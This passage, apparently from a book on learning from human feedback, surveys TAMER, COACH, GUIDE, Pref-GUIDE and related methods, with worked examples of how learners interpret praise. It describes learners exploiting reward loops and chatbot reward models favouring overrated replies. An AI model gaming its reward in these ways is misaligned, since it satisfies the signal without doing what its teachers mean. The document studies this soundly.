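Knox and Stone's trainers adapted to far-sighted robots by punishing more, but this often failed to remove the loops. A learner's behaviour can apparently lead people to think about incentives without making them good at it.

Explaining to people how the learner works may help, but the evidence is mixed. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment in which people learned a rule for comparing pieces of behaviour, and the program interpreted their comparisons using the same rule. One group learned to judge by regret, which measures how far behaviour falls short of the best available. The program reached near-optimal performance more often with this group's comparisons than with those of an untrained control group. Another group learned to add up the rewards within each piece,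 and the results were comparatively poor.

Whether teachers overlook loops or don't care about them matters little to an engineer considering maximising human feedback, because the loops will be there either way. It matters more to an engineer who wants to replace reward maximisation with something that fits what teachers mean, and answering the question requires evidence that doesn't depend on loops.

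### Punishments that do no harm

Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect punishment to teach through the message it carries. If punishment is an incentive, its effect should depend on how unpleasant it is, but in the first of four experiments, participants expected a harmless punishment that carried a message to work as well as a harmful one. In the second, people systematically preferred the harmless kind in some situations. In the other two, people readily looked for the message in a punishment and expected the punishment to teach more when that message was easier to infer.

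Failing to foresee a loop can't explain these results. But the results are about what people expect punishment to do, and a harmless punishment might be less effective than they expect.

People also punish for reasons other than sending a message. *Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment* reports an experiment with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which a player who defects while the other cooperates gains at the other's expense. Players could punish their partners, and some could also tell their partners how they felt after each round. Those who could do so punished this kind of betrayal less, which suggests that people punish partly to communicate their feelings. But they still punished it much too often to suggest that talking could replace punishment.

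Ho and colleagues accept that a reward or punishment can be both an incentive and a message. Teachers could in principle teach a dog that a shock means "right" and a biscuit means "wrong", but hardly anyone would choose that code. Rewards seem to work as signs of approval partly because they are pleasant.

What someone learns from a punishment also depends on who gives it. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, had 358 people read about invented societies in which an authority caught someone doing something unfamiliar, such as "daxing", and punished them harshly, mildly or not at all. Readers generally thought an act more wrong if the authority had punished it. This effect was nearly twice as large for authorities described as caring about justice as for those described as not particularly caring. If readers already believed the act was harmless, punishment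 mainly led them to judge the authority as biased and less concerned with justice. These readers were bystanders, but a learner that treats punishment as a message also has to make some assumption about the teacher's motives.

### Rewards for actions that haven't happened yet

In the dog experiments, the program stopped after every step and asked for a rating. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal gave people more freedom in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* and found that people also used rewards for other purposes. Eighteen people played a game in which they taught a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. Players could send a reward between −1 and +1 at any time, and could attach it to an object by clicking on it. The instructions described these signals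 as feedback. The learning program ignored the choice of object and treated every signal as an ordinary reward.

Fifteen of the 18 players rewarded the empty bowl or the empty tray while it was still on the shelf in front of Sophie. Leaving an empty bowl on a shelf accomplishes nothing, so the reward must have meant something like "use this next". Many players confirmed in interviews that they had been trying to direct Sophie to an object. Eight players gave fewer than half of their object rewards to the object Sophie had last used. An ordinary reinforcement learner will credit such a hint to its last action, which may have been a mistake.

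On average, 69.8 per cent of players' rewards were positive, and most players already favoured praise in the first quarter of the training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. Thomaz and colleagues offer two explanations. Players may have wanted to encourage the robot, and several said they thought it would learn better from positive feedback. Or they may have stopped giving negative rewards because Sophie didn't visibly react to them. If the first explanation is right, some praise means "keep trying" and does not evaluate the last action.

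Unlike Cobot's users, who mostly lost interest, these players gave increasingly more rewards per action over the first three quarters of training. In interviews, they said they had realized their feedback was helping, even if Sophie showed no immediate response. Many also tried attaching rewards to objects and stopped when they noticed that it made no difference. People can evidently change their understanding of how a learner works, which makes it more surprising that the dog trainers kept rewarding laps. People may notice more easily that a signal has no effect than that it has the wrong one.

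All but one of the players taught Sophie the task despite the mixed signals. It probably helped that the program gave fairly little weight to distant rewards, with a discount factor of 0.75.

One remedy is to give each kind of message its own channel. In a second paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) modified the robot so that it could use guidance about future actions. When they tested it with a new group of people, its learning improved significantly on several measures. A later version had a separate button for encouragement, and teachers who had it were less inclined to use the reward signal to encourage the robot. MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen* page also recommends that a robot show what it is about to do, for instance by looking at the object it will use, because teachers change their rewards as they form a clearer idea of the learner.

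### Would it be the same with a real learner?

The participants in these studies knew they were teaching cartoons, and the yard has only nine tiles, but Ho and colleagues argue that the message hypothesis should also hold for real dogs and children. They point out that dogs and children are good at getting rewards, so if people's feedback contains many loops, either people are very bad teachers or dogs and children take feedback at least partly as a message.

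The argument leaves out other ways a loop could end without the dog interpreting anything. A real dog gets tired, has its own reasons to go into the house, and has an owner who can carry it in. Ho and colleagues assumed that their learners cared only about feedback, and they left open whether parents create loops that their children exploit.

In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), 104 pairs of people played ten games each, and the teacher in each pair could send the learner any written message. Teachers judged the learner's behaviour in 63 per cent of the games, described what was good or bad in 34 per cent, and gave direct instructions in only 6 per cent. So people choose to give evaluative feedback even when they can say anything.

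The teachers tended to start with descriptions that corrected specific behaviour and to move to verdicts as the learner's score improved. An untrained program that receives only verdicts is therefore being taught in a way these teachers tended to avoid.

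## Predicting the teacher's rating of each action

If a teacher uses praise to tell a learner which steps were right, the learner can predict how the teacher would rate each available action and take the one with the highest predicted rating, without adding up the praise. Knox and Stone (2008) built a learner on this principle in *TAMER*, which stands for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". They extended it to faster tasks in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009).

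TAMER keeps an estimate, Ĥ(s,a), of the number the teacher would give for action a in state s. When feedback h arrives, TAMER compares it with the estimate for the action just taken and closes part of the gap. In the simplest version,

Ĥ(s,a) ← Ĥ(s,a) + α[h − Ĥ(s,a)],

where the step size α sets how much of the gap to close. TAMER then takes the action with the highest estimate in the new state and waits for more feedback. If the teacher gives none, the estimates stay as they are, because she may have looked away or finished training.

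Suppose the dog in the yard starts with an estimate of 0 for every step, and α is 0.5. It happens to go right from the start tile, into the garden, and its owner gives −1. The estimate for going right falls to −0.5, so next time the dog goes up, because the estimate for that step is still 0. The owner gives +1, and the estimate for going up rises to 0.5. Another +1 raises it to 0.75, and it keeps moving towards 1 with each further +1.

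The dog never experimented on purpose. It tried something new because its owner had punished its first choice, and Knox and Stone found that this was enough exploration for many tasks. It isn't enough if the teacher doesn't know about the best action. The dog's estimates of its owner's ratings don't have to be accurate, as long as the owner's favorite action on each tile has the highest estimate.

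Tetris has too many situations for a table with an estimate for each. Knox and Stone therefore described each placement of a piece by about twenty measurements, such as the changes in column heights and in the number of holes. TAMER learned a weight for each measurement, so praise for one placement also raised the estimates for similar ones.

### Why the dog goes home

A dog that learned as TAMER does wouldn't walk laps through the garden because, like any learner with γ = 0, it wouldn't add up the rewards over a lap. Its owner would still praise it for leaving the garden, but the dog would have no reason to enter it.

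Choosing the action with the highest predicted rating works only if the owner rates right steps higher than wrong ones. If she praises any step onto the path, as many of Ho and colleagues' participants did, a dog beside the house might predict the same rating for going in and for turning back, and it could do either. If she praised turning back slightly more, the dog would pace back and forth on the path forever, even though it doesn't add up ratings over time.

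TAMER thus leaves the hardest part of the task to the teacher, because Knox and Stone assume that she has already considered the long-term effects of each action when she rates it. In Mountain Car, one of their test tasks, a simulated car in a valley must drive back and forth to gain enough momentum to reach the top of a hill. A teacher who understands this will praise the car for driving away from the goal at the right moment. If a teacher praises only movement towards the goal, the car will keep trying to drive straight up, and TAMER has no way to correct her mistake.

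The method also assumes that each action has one fixed rating to predict. Knox and Stone doubted this from the start and called human ratings "a moving target", because they expected teachers to raise their standards as the learner improved. They recommended learning methods that can follow such changes. But the estimates lag behind the changes, and they update only for actions the teacher continues to rate.

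### Which decision was the praise for?

In Tetris, the program placed less than one piece per second, so trainers could rate each placement separately. In Mountain Car, the car chose an action roughly every 150 milliseconds, so by the time a trainer pressed a key, the action she meant to rate was already over.

Knox and Stone's solution is to divide each piece of feedback among recent decisions according to how likely the teacher was to mean each one. They begin with a probability distribution f for the teacher's delay. If a decision was in force from t₂ to t₁ seconds before the feedback, its share of the credit is

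c = ∫ f(x) dx, taken from t₁ to t₂.

The shares add up to 1, and delays under 0.2 seconds have zero probability because people can't react that fast. For the car, Knox and Stone treated all delays from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds as equally likely. A decision that fell entirely within this window therefore received 0.15/0.4, or 37.5 per cent, of the credit.

Each decision gets a much smaller share of the credit when a machine makes decisions faster. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) used TAMER to train a wheeled robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds. They spread the credit from each button press evenly over the decisions made 0.2 to 0.8 seconds earlier, so about 18 decisions got 5.5 per cent each. If the robot had turned for nine of them and driven forward for the other nine, both actions would have received equal praise,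 even if the trainer had liked only the turn. With more feedback, TAMER can learn to rate the two actions differently, provided they don't always occur together.

A similar problem arises when a person corrects a robot by taking over the controls. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) gives the example of a robot that drifts off its route and a supervisor who steps in just before it hits a tree. The robot learns to avoid trees but may not learn to stay on course. The delay can also grow during training, because supervisors who trust the robot wait to see whether it will recover. Zhu and colleagues ask the supervisor afterwards roughly how late each takeover was. Their program then compares stretches of driving that led to a takeover with stretches that didn't, to infer which actions to avoid. In simulated tests, this worked better than methods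 that ignored the delay.

### Tetris and bowling

Nine people, four of them with no background in computer science, trained TAMER to play Tetris. Their instructions, published in *Supplemental site for Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009), listed an expected time of about ten minutes for practice and 15 minutes for real training. By the third game, the program cleared an average of 65.89 lines. The quickest comparable program that learned without a teacher cleared about five lines in its third game and needed 120 games to reach 50.

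TAMER then stopped improving, whereas the best programs of the time cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. Most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought the program couldn't get any better. Knox and Stone thought the learning method was more likely at fault than the trainers. They suspected that the fixed step size was probably to blame, and that a weighted sum of twenty measurements might be too simple to represent a person's ratings.

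*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the weighted sum with a neural network so that the learner could work directly from the screen of an Atari bowling game. Each state consisted of two images with 51,200 pixels in total, which is a lot to learn from a few minutes of feedback. To make this easier, the researchers trained part of the network to compress the images into 100 numbers before any person was involved. The program also stored each piece of feedback and learned from it repeatedly during training.

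Trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell before giving feedback, two to four seconds after the decision that mattered, so Warnell and colleagues spread the credit for each signal over the decisions made 0.2 to 4 seconds earlier. At about 20 decisions a second, this covers 76 decisions. A distribution concentrated on shorter delays gave worse results.

Nine people each spent 15 minutes training Deep TAMER to play Bowling. After seven minutes, its average score was higher than the trainers' own, and by the end six of the nine programs played better than their trainers. The original TAMER learned nothing useful from the same game images. Several leading reinforcement learning programs of the time had trained for days and scored 35 to 70 out of a possible 270. Bowling suits this method unusually well because most people can tell a good throw from a bad one and see the result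 within seconds.

### Rating with a mouse

A study with nine trainers is too small to show how well a method works for people in general. In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) recruited 50 people with no training in the task, who each taught programs to play three games, for up to ten minutes per game. They gave continuous ratings by moving a mouse pointer over a scale instead of pressing keys. This simplified credit assignment, because the researchers could shift the whole stream of ratings back by a fixed delay of one or two seconds, depending on the game.

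Unlike TAMER, GUIDE chooses actions by adding the ratings to the game's own reward and maximising the long-run sum, with a discount factor of 0.99. This would normally encourage the agent to repeat a loop of approved actions, but the two harder games, searching a maze for treasure and chasing an opponent, deduct one point for every step. The highest rating adds only one point, so even a loop that earns constant approval can't produce a net positive reward.

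With the 15 trainers who had done best on a set of cognitive tests, GUIDE's success rate in these two games was up to 30 per cent higher than the same algorithm's without a trainer, and up to 50 per cent higher than that of an updated version of Deep TAMER. Across all 50 trainers, GUIDE beat Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points, although in bowling all the methods did about equally well. The comparison favours GUIDE, because it received the game's reward as well as the ratings, while Deep TAMER learned from the ratings alone. It therefore doesn't show that adding up ratings is better than predicting them one at a time.

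GUIDE also trains a neural network to imitate the teacher's ratings, and this network supplies the ratings after she leaves. Other researchers have tried to spare the teacher the effort of rating. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) describes a simulated robot arm that used a reward decoded from people's brain signals to learn to move objects around obstacles. It did much better than an arm with only a sparse programmed reward and about as well as one with a detailed programmed reward. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) describes robot learning from a limited set of recordings made in advance, using a signal based on blood flow in the brain.

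### When praise undoes a lesson

Better interfaces don't remove the assumption that an action has one fixed rating. This assumption caused a failure when MacGlashan and colleagues tried to train a robot to stay still whenever it saw a pink ball and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. The trainer first taught it to stay still by giving many rewards in rapid succession, which the program added up into one large signal, and then taught it to drive forward when it saw the cylinder alone. When the robot saw both objects together, it correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once for this, it drove forward.

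Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that with both objects in view, the predicted rating is 8 for staying and 5 for moving, and the step size is 0.5. The robot stays, and the trainer gives a single +1. TAMER treats this as a rating that was 7 lower than expected and closes half the gap, so the estimate for staying becomes

8 + 0.5 × (1 − 8) = 4.5.

Moving, at 5, now has the higher estimate. The trainer meant "yes, like that", but the program took the +1 as a poor mark.

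MacGlashan and colleagues designed this test to expose the flaw, and one of them acted as the trainer. But they saw the same weakness in ordinary training, where TAMER tended to forget earlier behaviors as it learned new ones. It failed to learn to go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder because training on the cylinder damaged what it had learned about the ball.

Fading praise is less risky for the dog in the yard. Ho and colleagues' participants gradually reduced their praise for correct steps, which would lower a TAMER dog's estimates for those steps too. But the correct steps will still have higher estimates than the wrong ones as long as the wrong ones' estimates are negative. Weak praise is risky when the learner has also been praised for the alternative, as the robot had been for driving forward.

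A smaller step size only delays the problem. At 0.1, the robot in the example would start moving after the sixth weak reward instead of the first. Deep TAMER relearns from stored feedback, which should also slow the forgetting because the early, generous ratings continue to count. But the learner then responds more slowly when the teacher has actually changed her mind.

The trainer could also punish the mistake. A single −1 would lower the estimate for moving from 5 to 2, and the robot would stay still again, although it might then become reluctant to approach the cylinder. Or the program could count all praise as +1, however strong it was, so that a weak reward would never look like a bad rating, but teachers could then not show that one good action was better than another. MacGlashan and colleagues' solution, an algorithm called COACH, does not predict ratings. Instead, any reward for staying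 makes the robot more likely to stay.

### Comparing ratings given close together

Another repair is to learn the predictions from comparisons. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) re-examined the ratings from GUIDE's 50 trainers and found that the same person often rated nearly identical behaviour very differently at different times. They believe trainers first rewarded exploration and later expected results. Inattention could produce the same pattern, but their repair doesn't depend on knowing the cause.

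They assume that a trainer's standards hardly change within five seconds. Each five-second window contains ten ratings, which yield 45 pairs, and in each pair the program notes which piece of behaviour had the higher rating. If the two ratings differ by less than 5 per cent of the scale, it records a tie. It then fits a reward model r so that the probability of preferring behaviour A to behaviour B is

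P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that the trainer will prefer A about 73 per cent of the time. This prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so if a trainer becomes stricter and marks everything two points lower, all the comparisons within a window stay the same.

Ji and Chen tested the reward models by letting the programs keep learning after the trainers left. With the 15 trainers who had the best cognitive scores, comparisons worked better than GUIDE's direct imitation of the ratings in all three games. With all 50 trainers, comparisons did slightly worse than GUIDE's method in the treasure hunt, which suggests that they can't make up for careless feedback. The best results came from having all 50 trainers' models vote on each pair. In the two harder games, programs trained on these votes outperformed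 programs with a detailed reward designed by experts.

### Predicting approval of a chatbot's reply

The reward models used in RLHF for language models commonly rely on the same formula. They predict approval, such as a paid rater's choice between two replies or, for one Meta model, a heart from a user. They usually score a whole finished reply, so a language model trained to get a high score for its next reply has no incentive to repeat a cycle of actions for more reward, just as a TAMER dog has no incentive to walk in circles.

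The difference is how hard the learner searches for a high prediction. The dog chooses among at most four steps, and its owner has probably rated all of them. A language model can produce an enormous number of replies, and people have rated almost none of them. Training pushes the model towards the replies that the reward model scores highest, which may be good or just overrated. If all the candidates are equally good and the errors in their predicted ratings follow a bell curve, the highest-scoring of four will be overrated by about one standard deviation on average, and the highest-scoring of a thousand by more than three.

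When TAMER's learner takes an action that its model rates too highly, the teacher sees it immediately and can punish it. A reward model that replaces the teacher will keep making the same mistake unless developers collect new judgments. In 15 minutes of Deep TAMER training at 20 decisions a second, the learner makes 18,000 decisions, all while a trainer watches. Warnell and colleagues contrast this with an early method for learning from comparisons, by Christiano and colleagues, in which the learner took about 10 million steps in a simulator. People could watch only a small fraction of those steps, though they kept providing new comparisons as the learner trained.

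## Feedback that judges an action against current behaviour

TAMER assumes that teachers give each action one fixed rating, and MacGlashan and colleagues tested this assumption. The alternative is that feedback is *policy-dependent*, meaning that a teacher's feedback on an action changes with how well the learner has been behaving. Wang (2020), in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Human Language and Evaluative Feedback Through Task Decomposition*, compares this to school grades. A student who usually gets a C is happy with a B, but a student with an A+ average is not.

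### One step, three ratings

MacGlashan and colleagues asked online workers to train a virtual dog in a yard two tiles high and five wide. The dog started on the second tile of the bottom row and had to reach the last tile of that row as fast as possible without touching the two tiles of grass in between. A "good" dog went up and around the grass in five steps. An "alright" dog also avoided the grass but first stepped left, away from the goal, so it needed seven steps. A "bad" dog walked straight across the grass.

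Each worker first saw how their dog had learned to behave. The dog then behaved that way for two walks, and the worker rated every step on a slider from −50 to 50. On the third walk, every dog behaved in the "alright" way, whatever feedback it had received. The researchers compared the ratings for the first step of that walk, which was to the left.

| Dog's behaviour on the first two walks | Mean rating of the step left | Median |
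|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The step was a mistake in all three cases, because the shortest safe route starts by going up. But workers whose dog had been trampling the grass tended to praise the step, and their ratings differed significantly from those of each of the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other.

Earlier studies had found that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, as Cobot's users did, but fatigue could also cause that decline. Fatigue can't explain why one group praises a step that another punishes. The experiment doesn't show whether the workers judged the step against the dog's habits or just against the last few walks they had seen. Someone who had watched a different dog trample the grass might have judged the step just as favourably.

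### Better than usual

MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that a teacher's feedback resembles an action's advantage, which is the action's value minus the value of what the learner would normally do. Their argument uses three actions, one bad, one middling and one best. Suppose these are worth 0, 5 and 10.

| Learner's current habit | Average value | Advantage of the worst action | Advantage of the middle action | Advantage of the best action |
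|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the worst | 0 | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| Takes each a third of the time | 5 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Always takes the best | 10 | −10 | −5 | 0 |

The middle action is always worth 5, but a teacher who reports advantages will praise a poor learner for taking it and punish a good one.

Animal trainers deliberately judge an action against the animal's current behaviour. In behavioural shaping, they reward a rough approximation of the behaviour they want and later stop rewarding it. They also learn to give the strongest feedback for the largest changes and to reduce praise once the animal has adopted a behaviour. Feedback based on advantage has all of these properties. Reducing praise also saves the teacher work, because she doesn't have to separate training from ordinary use and can respond less as there is less to improve.

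### Turning a verdict into a change of policy

MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm called COACH ("Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans") on this interpretation. (An unrelated method for learning from corrections has the same name.) Like the program that controlled the prosthetic arm, COACH has an actor that chooses actions, but the teacher takes the place of the critic.

The derivation starts from a standard result about policies with adjustable parameters, θ. Let ρ be the total discounted reward that the learner can expect from the start of the task. The direction in which to change θ so that ρ rises fastest is

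∇ρ = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a ∇π(s,a) Q(s,a),

where d(s) measures how often the learner visits state s, with later visits discounted, and ∇π(s,a) is the direction that makes action a more likely there. In effect, each action pulls the parameters towards itself in proportion to its value.

The learner doesn't have to calculate these sums, because it samples states and actions as it goes along. It takes some actions more often than others, so it divides by the probability of the action it took to keep common actions from counting too much. After each step, it changes its parameters by

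Δθ = αQ(s,a)∇π(s,a)/π(s,a),

where α is the step size.

Subtracting the same number from the values of all the actions in a state makes no difference on average. The probabilities of the actions always add up to 1, so any change that makes some more likely makes others less likely by the same total, and the subtracted number cancels. If that number is V(s), the value Q(s,a) becomes the advantage. This also makes the updates less erratic, as Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, explain. An ordinary critic has to estimate the advantage from the reward and its own predictions. But if the teacher's feedback f is already an estimate of the advantage, the learner can use it directly:

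Δθ = αf∇π(s,a)/π(s,a).

Suppose the dog on the start tile of the nine-tile yard has a preference score for each of its two possible steps, and the probability of going up is

π(up) = e^θ(up) / (e^θ(up) + e^θ(right)).

Both scores start at 0, so the dog goes up half the time. It goes up, and its owner gives +1. With α = 1, the score for going up rises by 0.5 and the score for going right falls by 0.5, which raises the probability of going up to 73 per cent. Another +1 raises it to 82 per cent. Unlike in TAMER, even weak praise always makes the praised action more likely.

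### Sharing credit with earlier steps

The update above credits a single decision, but a teacher needs time to react and may want to comment on more than one step. COACH accounts for reaction time with a fixed delay, which was six decisions (about 0.2 seconds) on the robot, and applies feedback only to decisions made before the delay.

To spread credit over several actions, COACH keeps an *eligibility trace*, a running record of the parameter changes that would make the learner's recent actions more likely. At each step, the program multiplies the record by a number λ between 0 and 1 and adds the entry for the newest eligible action. When feedback arrives, it applies to the whole record, so the most recent of these actions get the most credit. With λ = 0, only the newest eligible action gets credit. At 30 actions a second and λ = 0.95, an action taken one second before the newest eligible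 one gets about a fifth as much credit. With λ = 0.9999, an action taken a minute before it still gets more than 80 per cent as much.

In a pilot study, Wang found that some people gave feedback so often that it could destabilise learning with long traces. He points out that this can happen when feedback is only the sign of the advantage, +1 or −1. Exact advantages average out to zero under the learner's current policy, so feedback on later steps doesn't systematically favour or penalise earlier ones. But if one step in ten has an advantage of +9 and the other nine have −1 each, the average advantage is zero while the average sign is −0.8, and a long trace passes that negative feedback back to earlier steps. Wang suggests giving teachers separate signals for short and long traces.

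### Training a robot with a game controller

One of COACH's designers used two such signals to train the wheeled robot from the TAMER tests, a TurtleBot with a camera. Buttons on a Nintendo Wii controller sent either −1 or +1 with λ = 0.95, or +4 with λ = 0.9999. The robot learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes, including the time spent checking the result.

Three of them involved only a pink ball. The robot learned to follow the ball, to approach it from far away but back off when it was near, and to hide from it. For the fourth, the trainer taught the robot to go to the ball and turn away when it got close, then to do the same with a cylinder. When both were present, the robot went back and forth between them.

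The trainer taught the fifth behaviour, going to the cylinder, with *lure training*, a method borrowed from animal training. The robot first learned to follow the ball. The trainer then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and gave feedback of +4. The long trace spread this feedback over the turn towards the cylinder, the approach and the stop. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

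TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but neither of the combined ones. It credited only decisions from the last second, so it could not reinforce the whole approach during lure training. Its failure there is therefore stronger evidence for long traces than for the advantage interpretation. The trainer also knew how COACH worked and deliberately gave the kind of feedback it was designed for, so ordinary users might not get the same results.

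### Learning from pixels

The TurtleBot relied on measurements that the researchers had designed to pick out the ball and the cylinder. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) instead used a neural network that learned from Minecraft images. Their version, Deep COACH, stores each piece of feedback with up to ten preceding steps and learns from these records repeatedly. It also adds a strong incentive to keep the actions' probabilities nearly equal, so a few signals are enough to change which action is most likely.

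Two of the researchers trained it to walk to a gold block in the middle of a room and to patrol the edge of the room clockwise. Each task took 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than a hundred feedback signals. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block, but it needed a lot of feedback before its behaviour began to change. On patrol it often stopped and sometimes got stuck switching between left and right turns.

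The original COACH did poorly on both tasks. It sometimes settled on one action so firmly that no amount of feedback could change it. Arumugam and colleagues suspected that the cause was mapping complex images directly to a few actions. In *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*, Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020) predicted a similar problem from the update rule. They expected feedback to have little effect once an action's probability was close to 0 or 1, but did not test this. If the dog in the earlier example already goes up 99 per cent of the time, for instance, a −1 for going up lowers that probability by only about 0.02 percentage points. The TurtleBot used a variant that changes the preference scores directly, which should make it easier to correct.

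Reusing old feedback can mislead the learner if that feedback is policy-dependent. A teacher may praise a middling action in the first minute because it is better than what the learner did before, then punish the same action later. The program continues to learn from the earlier praise even after the punishment starts. Deep COACH corrects for changes in how likely the learner is to take each action, but not for changes in the teacher's standards.

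The trainers gave mostly negative feedback at first, and almost none once the program was patrolling correctly. The advantage interpretation predicts this pattern, but these trainers had designed the algorithm around that prediction.

### Do people really report advantages?

The experiment with the three kinds of dog is good evidence that feedback depends on the learner's past behaviour, but its results don't match the advantage closely. A dog that has always stepped left and does so again is doing no better or worse than usual, so the advantage of that step should be near zero, yet people punished it with an average rating of −18.3. The dog that had been good should have received the harshest ratings, because it had got worse, but its average was only −10.8.

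Wang suggests that trainers become disappointed when a learner stops improving. The workers had already rated the steady dog's step left on two walks, but the researchers had programmed the dog in advance, so the ratings had not changed its behaviour. The workers may have been comparing the step with the progress they expected by then, which is a higher standard than the dog's current behaviour.

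The mismatch also occurs with praise. Once a learner always takes the best action, that action's advantage is zero, yet Ho and colleagues found that people still gave substantial praise to a dog after a week of perfect walks. It would explain both results if feedback partly indicated whether a step was right and partly whether it was an improvement. People would then still scold a repeated mistake and give some praise for a perfect step. Wang himself accepts that the advantage can't represent human feedback perfectly.

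These departures should do little harm when traces are short. Extra praise for a correct step only makes the dog more likely to repeat it, and punishing a middling step encourages the dog to try something else.

More recent data don't establish whether trainers raise their standards as the program improves. Ji and Chen conclude that GUIDE's trainers did, based on plots that place similar pieces of behaviour close together and colour them by rating. The colours are mixed, especially in the two harder games, which shows that similar behaviour received different ratings but not that trainers became stricter over time.

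### What the proof asks of the teacher

The "convergent" in COACH's name refers to a proof that the learner will reach a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve. The proof requires the teacher's feedback to equal, on average, the value or the advantage of the action under the learner's current policy. The teacher can make random mistakes if they cancel out. The teacher can also be too generous, as long as the extra praise is the same for every action in a given state and the learner uses no trace. With a trace, extra praise in one state also rewards the steps that led there.

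Judging an action against the learner's current behaviour is hard because the teacher has to work out the action's long-term consequences, discount them correctly and compare the result with what the learner would otherwise have done. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that the teacher would have to "peer inside" the learner to know its policy, and in practice estimates it by watching. Deep COACH makes this harder because it always takes the most probable action, so a learner that prefers going up by 51 to 49 looks the same as one that is certain. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) notes that researchers have paid more attention to how programs learn from feedback than to whether users can tell if their feedback has improved a policy.

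Teachers may also give an entirely different kind of feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with TAMER and Q-learning, a standard reward-maximising algorithm, in a simulated grid where the learner had to go around a row of forbidden squares. Simulated teachers gave three kinds of feedback.

| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task's own reward | Learned well | Could fail to learn | Poor without a trace, reasonable with λ = 0.9 |
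| Praise for each correct step | Got caught in loops | Learned best | Nearly as good as TAMER |
| Exact advantage | Still failing after 100 attempts in 14% of runs | Never improved in 29% of runs | Learned best |

COACH was the most versatile of the three, but the last row favours it because no person could supply exact advantages. The comparison also used a simplified version of TAMER, which added each signal to its estimate instead of moving the estimate towards the signal.

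Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) examined three similar kinds of feedback mathematically in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*. They found that the original COACH can settle on a poor policy when the feedback is the task's own reward or a simple mark for right or wrong, because the algorithm ignores the discount factor, γ. In their example, going left earns 4 immediately and 10 a step later, while going right earns 10 immediately and nothing more. Going left is worth 4 + 10γ, so it is better only when γ is above 0.6, but COACH goes left whatever γ is.

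Shah and colleagues' version, E-COACH, multiplies each update by γ once for every step since the start of the attempt and keeps a trace that doesn't fade. They prove that it converges with all three kinds of feedback. But these changes also make it maximise the discounted sum of its feedback again, which brings back the problem of loops.

Their proof for right-or-wrong feedback assumes that a learner that always acts correctly earns 1 at every step forever, but in the nine-tile yard the praise stops when the dog enters the house. If the owner gives 1 for each correct step and 0 for each wrong one, with γ = 0.9, the direct route is again worth about 3.44. A dog that keeps stepping up from the start tile and back down earns 1 on every other step, which is worth about 5.26, so it has no reason to go in. Knox and Stone's remedy of sending the learner straight back to the start would satisfy the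 assumption and make the correct route worth 10.

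## Feedback as evidence about the right action, and the meaning of silence

TAMER and COACH both depend on the size of the teacher's signal, but the fourth interpretation of "good dog" needs only a verdict of right or wrong. In this interpretation, the owner has a *target policy* in mind, such as "up, up, right, right", and each verdict is evidence about that policy. The owner may misjudge a step or press the wrong button, so no single verdict is proof.

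### How much a verdict counts

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, turned this idea into an algorithm called Advise. Its one setting is the teacher's consistency C, the probability that she correctly labels an action right or wrong.

Suppose an action has received r "right" labels and w "wrong" labels. If the action really is right, the probability of getting those labels is C^r × (1 − C)^w. If it is wrong, the probability is (1 − C)^r × C^w. A learner that starts out thinking both equally likely can compare the two with Bayes' rule. After cancelling the factors they share, only the surplus of "right" over "wrong" labels, D = r − w, is left:

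P(right) = C^D / (C^D + (1 − C)^D).

If the owner has praised a step twice and never criticised it, D is 2. With C = 0.8, the probability that the step is right is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. With C = 0.6, it is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69. Five "right" labels and three "wrong" ones give the same probabilities, because D is again 2. At C = 0.5 the labels give no information, and below 0.5 the learner does best to treat each label as evidence for the opposite.

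When feedback is treated as evidence about the right action, praise can never count against an action. It did in TAMER, where the robot drove off after a weak reward. The drawback is that a teacher can't show that one right action is better than another.

Griffith and colleagues also assume that each state has only one right action, so a verdict on one action is evidence about the others. If, on the start tile, going up has received one "right" and going right has received one "wrong", then going up is 94 per cent likely to be correct when C is 0.8. The probability would be the same if going up had received two "right" labels instead.

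### Combining a teacher with a task's own reward

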